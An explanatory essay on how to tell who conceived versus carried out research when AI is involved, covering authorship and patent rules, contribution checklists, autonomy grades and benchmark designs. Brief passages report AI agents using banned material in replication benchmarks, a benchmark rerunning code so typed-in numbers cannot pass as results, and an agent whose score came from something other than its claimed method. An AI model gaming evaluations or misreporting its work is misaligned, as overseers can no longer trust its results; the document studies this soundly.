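# Separating Ideas from Execution When Measuring What AI Contributes to Research

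## What counts as having the idea, and what counts as carrying it out?

Producing a research result takes several kinds of work: thinking of a question and a way to answer it, choosing that idea over others, writing the code and running the experiments, interpreting the results, and writing the paper. AI systems now do some or all of this work, so readers can't tell from the statement "an AI made a discovery" which parts the AI did. Measuring what AI contributes starts with defining each part clearly enough that someone could check who did it.

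An AI agent is a program that runs on top of a large language model and takes actions as well as answering questions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use software tools, query databases and search the scientific literature on their own. An AI-scientist system links such agents to cover several stages of research, often from idea to paper. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines AI scientists as agents that propose research ideas, implement them and report the results. In a verifier-scored task, a program grades the result against a fixed metric, such as a model's error on data it has never seen, so no person has to judge the work.

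### One project, taken apart

Around 2019, a group of machine-learning researchers wanted a model that could turn a table, such as a list of facts about a person, into readable text after seeing only a few hundred examples. Li and Chen (2026) trace the project step by step in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, using the researchers' own account.

The group began with a pointer-generator network, a model that at each step either produces a word of its own or copies one from the input. This was a natural choice because the output mostly repeats values from the table. With 50 to 500 training examples, the network copied the values reasonably well, but the sentences it put them in were ungrammatical. The group concluded that the task needs two skills, copying and fluent writing, and that only copying is easy to learn from so little data. A literature search turned up pre-trained language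 models that had just appeared, including GPT-2. The researchers then reread the pointer-generator paper and noticed that the network switches between a language model and a copying mechanism. They could replace the language model, which was the weak half, with a pre-trained one, and this hybrid is the idea in the published paper.

*Conception* means originating the research question, hypothesis or method that a result depends on. Here it covers the question about small data, the first plan and its replacement. *Selection* means deciding which of several available ideas or experiments to pursue. The group chose to keep the copying mechanism rather than drop it and just train GPT-2 further on their tables. *Execution* means implementing an idea and running the experiments it calls for. In this case, that meant coding two models, training them on 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples, and running the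 baselines.

*Interpretation* is deciding what the results show and what to do next, and it may have been the most valuable work in this project. Li and Chen point out that a system which saw only a score from the first run might well have decided to "use GPT-2" too. It would have had no reason to keep the copying half, because someone found that reason by reading the bad sentences and noticing what was wrong with them. *Writing* is turning all this into a paper.

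A person or an AI could fill any of these roles. An AI could have suggested the swap, ranked it against the alternatives, written the training code, spotted the pattern in the garbled output or drafted the text, and it could have done any one of these without the others. Real projects divide the work differently. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), which tests whether AI models can read distorted text that people still find legible, credits a human researcher with the idea, the framing and the central conclusions, and AI with most of the execution and much of the drafting. *LECTOR* (2025), which presents a system for scheduling what a learner should review, reports that people provided an initial direction and some existing papers, and that AI did the rest of the hypothesis development, all the experiments and analysis, and nearly all the writing.

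*LECTOR*'s statement follows a checklist from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI as the main author of every paper. Authors had to estimate AI's share of four things: hypothesis development, experimental design and implementation, analysis and interpretation, and writing. In 23.3 percent of the 253 complete submissions, authors claimed at least 95 percent AI contribution in all four. Bianchi and colleagues report that, across the whole set, people did more in the early stages and left more of the later ones to AI.

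That checklist puts designing an experiment and coding it on the same line, which makes it hard to separate the two. It also has no line for selection, and neither does the table in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which assigns nine aspects of research to humans or AI under five styles of working. This omission matters because ideas are often not scarce. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Idea2Plan* that scientists have more promising ideas than time to pursue them. Selection also happens repeatedly. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) list 24 types of decision that recur through a project, including what to do next, when to stop, and whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon the current direction.

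### Conception comes in levels

"Who had the idea?" is still too coarse a question, because a project contains ideas of very different sizes. The broadest is the choice of problem, which here was generating text from tables with little data. Next is the hypothesis that a model doesn't have to learn fluent writing from the tables at all. Then comes the method, in this case the swap inside the network. The narrowest is the design of a single experiment, such as training at four data sizes to see where each model breaks down.

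Agents that improve a score fall in the middle and lower part of this range. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on the training code of a small language model. As he describes it in a quote in the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut training time by 11 percent when Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model.

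The agent came up with the changes. Karpathy chose the problem, the metric, the five-minute limit and the rule for keeping a change, so he had partly settled which changes would be kept before the agent started. An agent told to "improve this score" may come up with methods, perhaps good ones, but it did not come up with the problem.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of verifier-scored research tasks, sorts solutions into four classes, from routine to new. A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one contains a part that does not exist in the literature. An agent that finds a better learning rate and one that invents a new kind of network have both had an idea in some sense, but it would be a mistake to count these as the same achievement.

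In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose three grades for the top level, with mathematics in mind. A problem is human-formulated if the AI receives it ready to solve. It is AI-refined if a person supplies a broad objective and the AI proposes a subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction. It is AI-originated if there is evidence that the AI had only general guidance about the field, identified the question itself, and gave a substantive account of why it was new and significant before anyone chose to pursue it. A close variant of a question that a person asked does not qualify. By this standard, *LECTOR* is probably AI-refined, even though AI did a very large share of the work.

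It is harder to tell where conception ends and execution begins, because one idea permits many sound plans. Huang and colleagues give the example of a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), where two teams could reasonably pick different datasets and different assumptions about the attacker. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test. A written idea is incomplete if two competent implementers could make materially different choices about the core method and nothing in the text settles which one the author meant. Routine settings and engineering details do not count. Whoever makes the missing choice is doing some of the conceiving.

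Ma and colleagues applied the test to 24 AI-written proposals that human experts had carried out for an earlier study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In seven of them, a human executor filled a gap of this kind by supplying a piece of the method. A tally of "AI ideas" would have counted that piece as the AI's.

### Why the finished paper does not settle it

Two hypothetical teams publish the same finding, that an image classifier handles blurry photos better if blurred examples are added to its training only near the end. On the first team, a researcher has the hunch, chooses it over two safer ideas and sketches the experiment. An AI agent writes the code, does sixty training runs and tabulates the accuracy. The researcher sees from the table that the timing of the blur is what matters.

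In the second team, a manager gives an agent the classifier and asks for better accuracy on blurry photos. The agent comes up with the idea of adding the blur late, decides to test it before its other ideas, and specifies the runs. It can't access the team's computers, so a student writes all the code, launches the runs, and sends back the numbers, which the agent explains. Both teams have an AI draft the paper.

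A person picked the problem in both teams. The first agent has shown that it can program, while the second has shown that it can come up with a method, choose it and understand the outcome. The two teams' code, accuracy tables and text could still be identical. Anyone deciding which agent to trust with an open question would want to know the difference but could not learn it from the publications.

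A benchmark score has the same defect. A gain of seven points might come from a clever idea implemented badly or from a standard method tuned patiently. As Zeng and colleagues put it, an end result reflects a sequence of choices and the quality of the execution, so it cannot show which choices were good.

These problems predate AI. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because although the facts in a paper may be accurate, the standard format misrepresents the thinking that led to them. Li and Chen add that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. Readers could accept this as long as they could assume that the people named on the title page had done the thinking, whatever it was.

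Separating ideas from execution requires a record of the process. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a short report, drawn from the log of a human-AI collaboration, that marks each point where the research changed direction and lists what the person and the AI each contributed to the change. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) automate something similar with software that breaks a conversation into goals and specific requirements and traces who introduced each one. In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, people did 75 to 89 percent of the goal-shaping and models did nearly all of the execution. The models' share grew as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis they ended up introducing more requirements than the users did.

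Asking the participants is a weaker substitute. When Kim and colleagues showed ten users an analysis of their own conversations, the users' estimates of who had contributed what moved by almost two points on a five-point scale. That is a tiny sample, but it should lower one's confidence in self-reported percentages like those at Agents4Science. Tian and Narayanan object to such percentages on principle. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and importance to the result would each give a different figure, and a human step may be what made the AI's step possible. They would rather have authors describe who did what. (Journals and patent offices, which must assign credit one way or another, have rules of their own.)

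### The objection that ideas and execution are intertwined

All this assumes that having an idea and carrying it out are separable, and there is a serious case that they are not. The central idea of the table-to-text project came after coding had begun, when somebody looked closely at how a run had failed. Kim and colleagues find the same pattern on a smaller scale, with users working out what they want after seeing an output. In a hand-checked sample, when an AI had indirectly prompted a user's new requirement, the usual trigger (60 percent of cases) was a draft or other output that the AI had just produced. In many AI-scientist systems, too, the agent proposes each change while it works on running code. If ideas grow out of execution, then an experiment that separates the thinker from the implementer deprives the thinker of raw material, and its results may be an artifact of that separation.

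Ideas and execution can be told apart even when they are interleaved. Philosophers of science have long separated conceiving a theory from validating it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that they do not usually mean that one is complete before the other begins. William Whewell, who in 1840 distinguished the "happy thought" from its development and testing, described scientists going back and forth between facts and ideas. Each act needs to be attributed to someone, whenever it occurs, so interleaving only adds more acts to the list. In the table-to-text project, one can still say who ran the first model, who diagnosed the failure and who thought of the swap.

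It also makes the list harder to compile afterwards. Li and Chen observe that code versions and experiment logs can confirm the order of events, but that the reasons behind them can only be learned from the researchers' own account. Tian and Narayanan concede that the contributions in a long back-and-forth with an AI may be too entangled to reconstruct one by one, and that a general description of the roles is then the best anyone can give.

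A blurred boundary can still be useful if the people who apply it mostly agree. Two annotators mostly agreed when they used Ma and colleagues' test to judge independently whether written methods were complete enough to implement. Their agreement on 163 real cases was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One can check whether separating the thinker from the implementer distorts the measurement by running the same system with and without the separation. Jaffe and Sherburn, whose benchmark has one model design experiments and another code them, did this and found no detectable loss. One can also keep the implementer fixed and change only the ideas. Yu and colleagues took the agent that runs experiments for The AI Scientist-v2, an AI-scientist system, and gave it ideas from a separate program in place of the system's own. Across eight machine-learning tasks, the agent won 75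 percent of its head-to-head comparisons with rival systems when using the imported ideas and 56 percent when using the system's own. The average improvement in score was almost the same (0.167 against 0.160), so this is modest evidence that the ideas mattered. On one of the eight tasks, the researchers could not find the proposed mechanism anywhere in the saved code, so the agent's score there apparently came from something else.

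## How do authorship rules and patent law divide the credit?

Suppose a materials scientist wants a water filter that clogs less. She asks an AI system for methods, and it returns ten, each with a hypothesis about why filters clog and a recipe for a coating that should prevent it. She picks the seventh, and a technician in her lab makes the coating and runs the flow tests. The scientist analyses the data, finds that the filter works, and writes the paper.

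In the filter project, the scientist chose the problem and did the selection and interpretation, the AI conceived the hypothesis and the method, and the technician did most of the execution. Journals and patent offices would describe the project differently, because they need to know who deserves credit for the filter and who is responsible if the flow tests turn out to be wrong, rather than whose work caused the result. The answers to these questions overlap enough for one list of names to serve fairly well when all the contributors are people, but not in this project.

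### Contributor roles and authorship in journals

Many journals use the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles, to state who did what on a paper. *CRediT role descriptors*, from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), gives the official definitions. Two roles fall under conception. Conceptualization covers ideas and the "formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims", and Methodology covers the design of methods and the creation of models. The other twelve roles divide roughly as follows.

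| Kind of work | CRediT roles |
|---|---|
| Conception | Conceptualization; Methodology |
| Selection | None |
| Execution | Investigation; Software; Data curation; Formal analysis; Validation |
| Interpretation | None of its own, though Formal analysis covers part of it |
| Writing | Writing – original draft; Writing – review & editing; Visualization |
| Support and management | Funding acquisition; Project administration; Resources; Supervision |

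*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) lists example tasks for every role. Identifying a problem and developing a hypothesis both come under Conceptualization, so the scientist and the AI would share that label, and a reader could not tell who did which. The AI's recipe comes under Methodology, but the scientist's filter, the choice of the seventh suggestion, has no obvious place. Interpreting results appears only under Supervision, as something a supervisor helps a team to do.

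In practice, the AI's share might not appear at all. Publishers use CRediT to describe authors' contributions, so a journal could leave Methodology blank or give it to the scientist. Hosseini and colleagues, writing for the committee that manages the taxonomy, acknowledge that the roles date from 2015 and that AI is one reason to update them, but say the resources for a revision are not currently available. In 2024, only 22.5 percent of the articles, preprints and conference papers with searchable full text in one large database used CRediT.

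NISO stresses that CRediT does not determine who is an author. For that, many medical journals turn to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, *or* to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of data
- drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important content
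- final approval of the version for publication
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work

Because of the "or" in the first criterion, a person can be an author without contributing any of the ideas. The scientist qualifies through her analysis, and would do so even if she had also taken the problem from the AI. The technician qualifies through data collection if he also reviews the draft, approves it and accepts accountability. The committee says that everyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet the others. A byline that follows these rules is therefore not evidence that anyone on it had the idea.

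The AI would meet the first criterion if it were a person, and it could easily draft a paper, but it fails on accountability. In the committee's view, a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, honesty and originality, so journals should not accept one as an author. The human authors must instead describe how they used AI, in the acknowledgments if it helped with the writing and in the methods section if it collected data, analysed them or made figures. The general instruction covers an AI that supplied the method, but none of these examples does. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section the committee added in January 2026, has users disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. "We used a chatbot to suggest coatings" would probably satisfy it, but readers would not learn whether the winning recipe was the chatbot's.

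### Why the case against AI authors leaves the causal question open

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend the rule against AI authors. After publication, an author may have to answer questions about the data, correct the record or respond to an allegation of misconduct. In their view, only a moral agent, meaning someone who understands a duty and is motivated to act on it, can take this responsibility. They argue that there is not enough evidence that current AI agents have the properties this requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness and emotions like guilt. They concede that some philosophers set a lower standard for moral agency, and that future systems might meet the stricter one.

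Even if Resnik and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that the AI contributed little. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an act only if that person caused it, is a moral agent and had a relevant duty. In one of their examples, a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage but is not morally responsible for it, while the parent, who should have been watching, may be. Similarly, an AI that is not a moral agent can still cause things, and Resnik and colleagues say plainly that AI research agents have causal agency. Their conclusion is compatible with an AI having supplied every idea in a paper.

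Critics of the rule point to projects in which the AI did almost everything. Under current policies such a paper may have no eligible author, so some would name the AI as an author. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should take a larger part, preferably from the beginning. Failing that, someone could audit the data, repeat an experiment or propose another interpretation. This is a reasonable way to ensure that somebody can answer for the paper, but it doesn't change who thought of the method. Anyone who read the resulting byline as evidence of what AI can do would be misled.

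*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind AI agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. People wrote the final version of every paper from the project, and the researchers list only people as authors because they hold that only humans can be accountable for a paper. They do this even where the AI's contribution would traditionally have merited co-authorship. In one of the papers, which calculates constants called eigenweights, the AI generated all of the mathematical content.

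An AI probably has no use for credit as a reward, but people also use credit to decide whom to trust with the next problem. A funder who reads that the materials scientist invented the coating will think that she is good at inventing coatings, when the evidence shows only that she once picked a good one from a list. To address this, Resnik and colleagues want disclosures to specify whether the system designed the experiments or carried them out, which would be a real improvement on just naming the tool.

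### Conception in patent law

Patent law comes closer to crediting whoever had the idea. In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Under the legal test in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office's current instructions to its examiners, conception is the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must have a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and be able to describe it in detail. The solution must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experimentation.

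In patent law, making an invention and showing that it works is called reduction to practice. Someone who does only this for another person's finished idea is not an inventor. A technician who makes a coating from a complete recipe is therefore not an inventor, although the same work could make the technician an author under the ICMJE criteria.

Whether the scientist conceived the invention depends on how much the AI gave her. When she typed her request, she had only a general goal. If the seventh suggestion was "try a coating that repels grease", she conceived the invention by finding one that worked. If the suggestion was a full recipe, a definite idea of the whole invention existed before she read it. Ma and colleagues drew a similar line for research proposals, where whoever makes a missing choice about the core method does part of the conceiving.

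The AI cannot be the inventor in either case. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that only natural persons can be inventors. The ruling concerns who may hold the title, and the patent office applies it to foreign applications too, so if an application filed abroad names a person and an AI as joint inventors, its US counterpart must list only the person. The number of listed inventors then differs between the two countries, even though the invention and its history are the same.

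The harder issue is whether the scientist can be the inventor of a coating she picked from a list, and the office has changed its approach to it. In its February 2024 guidance, the office relied on the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. The person must have contributed significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality when measured against the full invention, and it must do more than explain what is already well known. If the AI supplied a full recipe, a scientist who had only picked number seven would have had trouble meeting this standard.

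In November 2025 the office withdrew the 2024 text entirely. It now says the *Pannu* factors serve only to compare people with one another. An AI is not a person, so joint inventorship does not arise when one human works with an AI. The office considers AI systems tools, like laboratory equipment and databases, even though they may "generate ideas". Examiners should ask only whether the human conceived the invention under the ordinary test.

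It is not obvious whether the scientist passes that test. Courts have long allowed inventors to use the ideas of others, and once she has read the recipe she can describe the complete invention in detail. But the idea is supposed to form in the inventor's mind, and she received this one already complete. For plant patents, including those on varieties developed with AI, the office requires the inventor to have helped create the plant, as well as recognising that it was unique and reproducing it. If courts read the general test as strictly, picking a finished recipe would not be enough, and the coating might have no inventor.

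Rich and Borella (2025), writing on a patent-law blog, note that both versions of the guidance rely on the same court decisions. They attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. The scientist's application therefore probably has a better chance than it would have had in 2024, though the case law and the AI's part in the work are the same. The office also generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so unless something prompts a closer look, the official record of who conceived the coating is whatever she wrote on the form.

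### Checklists and autonomy grades made for AI

Other schemes start from the AI's share of the work. On the Agents4Science checklist, authors placed each of four stages in one of four bands: at least 95 percent human, mostly human, mostly AI, or at least 95 percent AI. The scientist would struggle to fill it in. Hypothesis development includes choosing the topic, which she did, and forming the hypothesis, which the AI did. The next stage combines design, which the AI did, with implementation, which the technician did. A fair answer for both stages would be near the middle, the same as for a project where a person and an AI worked out every detail together.

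It is also unclear how much her choice should count. One completed checklist, in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), describes a similar arrangement in which AI agents developed the topic, theory and hypotheses, and a human "mentor" approved or rejected their ideas. The paper contrasts this role with contributing directly to the conceptual work. Another team might have counted the same approvals as half of that work.

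Bianchi and colleagues, who organised the conference, compared the checklists of submitted and accepted papers. Projects that were almost entirely AI's work, by their authors' estimates, made up 23.3 percent of submissions but 14.9 percent of accepted papers. The organisers take this to suggest that better work tended to involve more human input. They may be right, but the conference accepted only 48 papers, so the gap amounts to about four papers. People who hand everything to an AI may also put less effort into the project generally. The share of papers with a mostly-AI contribution at every stage hardly differed, at 56.7 percent of submissions and 55.3 percent of accepted papers.

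An alternative is to grade how independently the AI worked. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels, from an ordinary computing tool at level 0 to a system at level 5 that finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. A level 1 system performs one bounded task, while a level 3 system chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates its model, all within a question set by people. The AI in the filter project did one thing when asked, so it is arguably at level 1, even though it supplied the central idea. A robot laboratory that tries a thousand coatings according to a chemist's general plan would be at level 3. The paper states that its levels describe human intervention and do not measure intelligence or scientific merit.

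For mathematics, Feng and colleagues suggest three grades of autonomy: primarily human, human-AI collaboration, and essentially autonomous. They rate the significance of the result separately, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. Publicity about AI discoveries often conflates autonomy with significance. By their own ratings, one of Aletheia's autonomous results was publishable research and the others had minor or negligible novelty.

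Their middle grade is too broad to show who had the idea. Two mathematicians, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, were trying to prove inequalities about systems in which two types of molecule interact. Aletheia gave them a high-level strategy, and they worked out the rigorous proof. In places they kept only the AI's statements and proved them independently. They had given the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. This is a real example of the filter project, in which the AI conceives the idea and people select and execute it. Feng and colleagues note that it reverses the usual arrangement, in which people break a project into technical questions for the model to answer. But if the mathematicians had supplied the strategy and the AI had supplied an essential part of the proof, the grade would still have been "human-AI collaboration".

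The top grade has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't reflect who posed the problem. The eigenweights paper counts as essentially autonomous because, apart from posing the original problem, humans contributed only to the exposition. Tian and Narayanan's scheme, which grades who formulated the problem, would class the same paper as human-formulated. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would probably overestimate what the AI did.

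The label "autonomous" can also apply to a solution but not to the process of finding it. In December 2025, the DeepMind team ran its AI agent Aletheia on 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and narrowed them to 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. In 50 of the 63, however, the AI had answered a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, five were solutions Aletheia had found in the existing literature, four were rediscoveries of published results, and four were new, though two of the new ones answered only part of a problem. The AI did the mathematics for the four new solutions, but people did much of the work of picking them out.

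The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a broader record, a community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it as an observational register of varied activity, in which the number of entries in a category can differ from the number of distinct problems. Scientific American reported from Tao's page that AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly by locating existing solutions. This work is useful, but under CRediT it would count as Investigation, and the wiki's separate categories let readers see that it does not amount to a hundred new proofs. Feng and colleagues ran all 700 problems because, they observe, people tend to report only successes in public forums. For the same reason, the wiki cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

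### Disclosures and decision records

A grade reduces a project to one label. A fuller account would list what the AI suggested and what people did with it, but current disclosures rarely do. *Who did the thinking*, from the UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source offices at the University of California, reports on 547 environmental-science papers that used large language models. The papers routinely name the model but almost never record which analytical approaches it suggested, or which of those the researchers accepted, rejected or revised. *Disclosure is not documentation* makes the same distinction in its title. A statement can comply with a journal's policy without showing the work behind it.

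In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, a December article in PLOS Biology, the information scientist Christoph Trattner (2026) of the University of Bergen writes that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. Since AI systems now help people decide what to study, he wants researchers to keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices. For the filter, such a record could hold the scientist's request, all ten suggestions, the date she picked the seventh and her reasons. It would be the only document so far to show that she made a selection.

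A decision record does not have to cover every use of AI. The International Science Council's draft standard (2026) would require disclosure when AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research. Suggesting ten candidate methods clearly meets that threshold. Help with grammar usually would not, though the drafters note that in philosophy even language editing may count as substantive.

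Some scientists doubt that disclosing AI use is worthwhile. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, sides with the editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which does not require disclosures. The argument is that authors remain responsible for what they publish, AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section, and reviewers have to check the evidence whoever produced it. This policy is coherent for a journal mainly concerned with whether a paper is right, but it offers little to someone who wants to know what AI contributed.

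### What self-reported roles cannot measure

Turner's practical objection applies to every scheme here that relies on people's own accounts. No detector can establish whether an author asked a chatbot for an argument and then wrote every sentence themselves, so dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box empty while honest ones have to explain themselves. Many seem to leave it empty. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 survey by *Nature* in which 17 percent of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47 percent had not done so but would be willing to. The UC OSPO Network puts actual use of AI in research at three to ten times the rate of formal disclosure.

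The errors run in both directions, so one can't correct the figures simply by raising them. Feng and colleagues warn that mathematicians now have a reason to overstate the AI's part in their work, because doing so brings publicity. Agents4Science accepted only papers led by AI, which gave authors a reason to report a large AI share. A record kept during the work is harder to distort than a percentage estimated at the end, but the researcher still decides what goes into it.

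Suppose, though, that the materials scientist keeps a complete and honest record showing that the AI proposed the coating and she chose it. The record doesn't show whether she would have thought of the coating herself a week later, in which case the AI saved her a week. It also doesn't show how good her choice was. If all ten coatings would have worked, she could have picked one at random, and the AI deserves most of the credit for the method. If nine would have failed and she could tell, her judgement may have been the scarcest contribution to the project. The result also depends on the technician's skill, since a good recipe can fail if it is carried out carelessly. ICMJE concedes a similar limit when it says that publishing contributors' roles leaves open the "quantity and quality of contribution" that should make someone an author. To find out what her choice was worth, somebody would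 have to make the other nine coatings with the same care and put them through the same tests.

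## How can an experiment separate the quality of an idea from the quality of its execution?

Differences between the results would come mostly from the recipes if one technician made all ten of the materials scientist's coatings, and mostly from the technicians if ten technicians each made the same coating. Experiments on AI research use the same logic, with an executor (the person or agent who carries out an idea) in the technician's place.

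### Different ideas, one executor

An experimenter can compare sources of ideas by putting ideas from each source in a common format, giving them all to the same executor or pool of executors, and scoring the results on the same test. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* randomly assigned human researchers to execute either AI or human ideas, while Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* uses a fixed AI coder as the executor.

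*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated executor that can handle hundreds of ideas. A model reads an idea and an existing codebase and drafts ten versions of the code changes. It gets two chances to revise a version that doesn't fit the codebase, and the system runs the first one that fits. In one comparison, GPT-5 carried out 50 ideas from each of several models. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The original method gave 48.0 percent accuracy, and the best idea from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B raised this to 50.2 percent.

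An executor shared by all sources can still favor some sources' ideas over others. In the mathematics task, 84 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran and produced a valid result when Claude implemented them, compared with 42 percent when GPT-5 did. On a second task, training a small language model faster, the figures were 90 and 78 percent. GPT-5 may be the worse programmer, which would lower every source's success rate by about as much, or it may have particular trouble with Claude's ideas, which would make the comparison unfair to Claude. Distinguishing these explanations would require Claude to implement GPT-5's ideas as well.

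The same design can compare whole strategies for deciding what to try next. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Every agent used the same underlying model, code editor and experiment runner, and had 100 experiments per run. The AI Scientist-v2, which searches a branching tree of ideas in four stages, averaged an improvement of 0.193, while Karpathy's much simpler loop, which keeps any change that helps, averaged 0.192. If each agent had used its own coding tools, these similar scores could have come from a better strategy paired with worse tools. The design doesn't compare different models' ideas, because one model produced them all. Each agent also writes its own instructions to the shared editor, so an agent that writes more precise instructions probably gets better code.

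### One idea, different executors

A replication benchmark gives every agent the same published idea and scores how well each one carries it out. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and asked them to rebuild the experiments from scratch. An author of each paper helped write a marking scheme, which the agent never sees, that breaks the replication into small pass-or-fail requirements. There are 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers, and each checks whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs its code again on a fresh machine, which makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results. An AI judge then marks the work.

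The benchmark also has to give every agent the same idea. Each paper comes with clarifications from its authors so that agents don't have to guess at missing details. Agents may not look at the authors' code, and Starace and colleagues gave a zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that used banned material.

Benchmarks differ in how much of the thinking they supply. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) provides the authors' code and data, so the agent mainly has to get them working. *PaperBench* provides only the paper and the clarifications. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a research question, an outline of the method and a codebase with the relevant scripts removed, and the agent must design the experiment, run it and draw the conclusion. Huang and colleagues provide just an idea and ask for a plan, which is not carried out. An agent that receives less has to develop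 and interpret more itself, so its score is less purely a measure of execution.

It helps to score the stages separately, as Kon and colleagues do. The agents they tested in 2025 often scored 20 to 35 percent on single aspects such as design or implementation, but got an entire experiment right, with working code, at most 0.5 percent of the time.

These numbers are now old. The best agent in the original *PaperBench* tests scored 21.0 percent, while LLM Stats lists 63.5 percent for Kimi K2.5, which is no longer a recent model either. Some of that rise could come from memorization, since newer models may have trained on the 2024 papers or their code. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by using papers that appeared after the tested models' training cutoffs.

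A bad result is also easier to interpret in replication than in original research. The authors have already made the idea work, so an agent can assume that its code is probably at fault. With a new idea, the idea itself might be bad.

### Crossing ideas with executors

Neither design shows whether some ideas suit some executors better than others. For that, the experimenter has to pair every source of ideas with every executor. The standard model for such an experiment is:

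outcome = mean + idea effect + executor effect + interaction

The mean is the average score over all pairings of idea source and executor. The idea effect is how far a source's ideas score above or below the mean, averaged over executors. The executor effect is how far an executor's projects score above or below the mean, averaged over idea sources. The interaction is what remains of a particular pairing's score after subtracting the mean and both effects.

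Suppose that reviewers score finished projects out of 10, with these invented averages:

| | Human executor | AI executor |
|---|---|---|
| Human idea | 6 | 4 |
| AI idea | 5 | 5 |

The mean is 5. Both idea effects are 0, because human ideas average 5 and so do AI ideas. The executor effect is +0.5 for the humans and −0.5 for the AI. These terms predict 5.5 for the all-human pairing, which actually scores 6, so its interaction is +0.5. The all-AI pairing also has an interaction of +0.5, and the two mixed pairings have −0.5. (Real scores also vary by chance, so each pairing needs several projects. With only one each, nobody could tell an interaction from luck.)

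Moving from all-human to all-AI lowers the score by 1 point, but how much of that loss we attribute to the idea depends on whether we switch the idea or the executor first. If we switch the idea first, the score falls from 6 to 5, and switching the executor afterwards changes nothing, so the idea gets −1 and the executor 0. If we switch the executor first, the score falls from 6 to 4, and switching to the AI's idea then raises it to 5, so the idea gets +1 and the executor −2.

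The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages the two orders. It gives the idea 0 and the executor −1. These figures add up to the right total and the rule treats both factors alike, but the split is still a convention. The two orders disagree by 2 points because of the interaction (6 − 4 − 5 + 5 = 2). Those 2 points depend on the combination of idea and executor, and the Shapley value assigns half to each. If the all-AI pairing had scored 3, there would be no interaction, and either order would give −1 for the idea and −2 for the executor.

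A lab should prefer human ideas if its executors are human and AI ideas if they are AI, because the matching ideas average a full point higher in each case. Someone who saw only the Shapley values might conclude that it doesn't matter whose ideas a lab uses, so it is better to publish all four averages.

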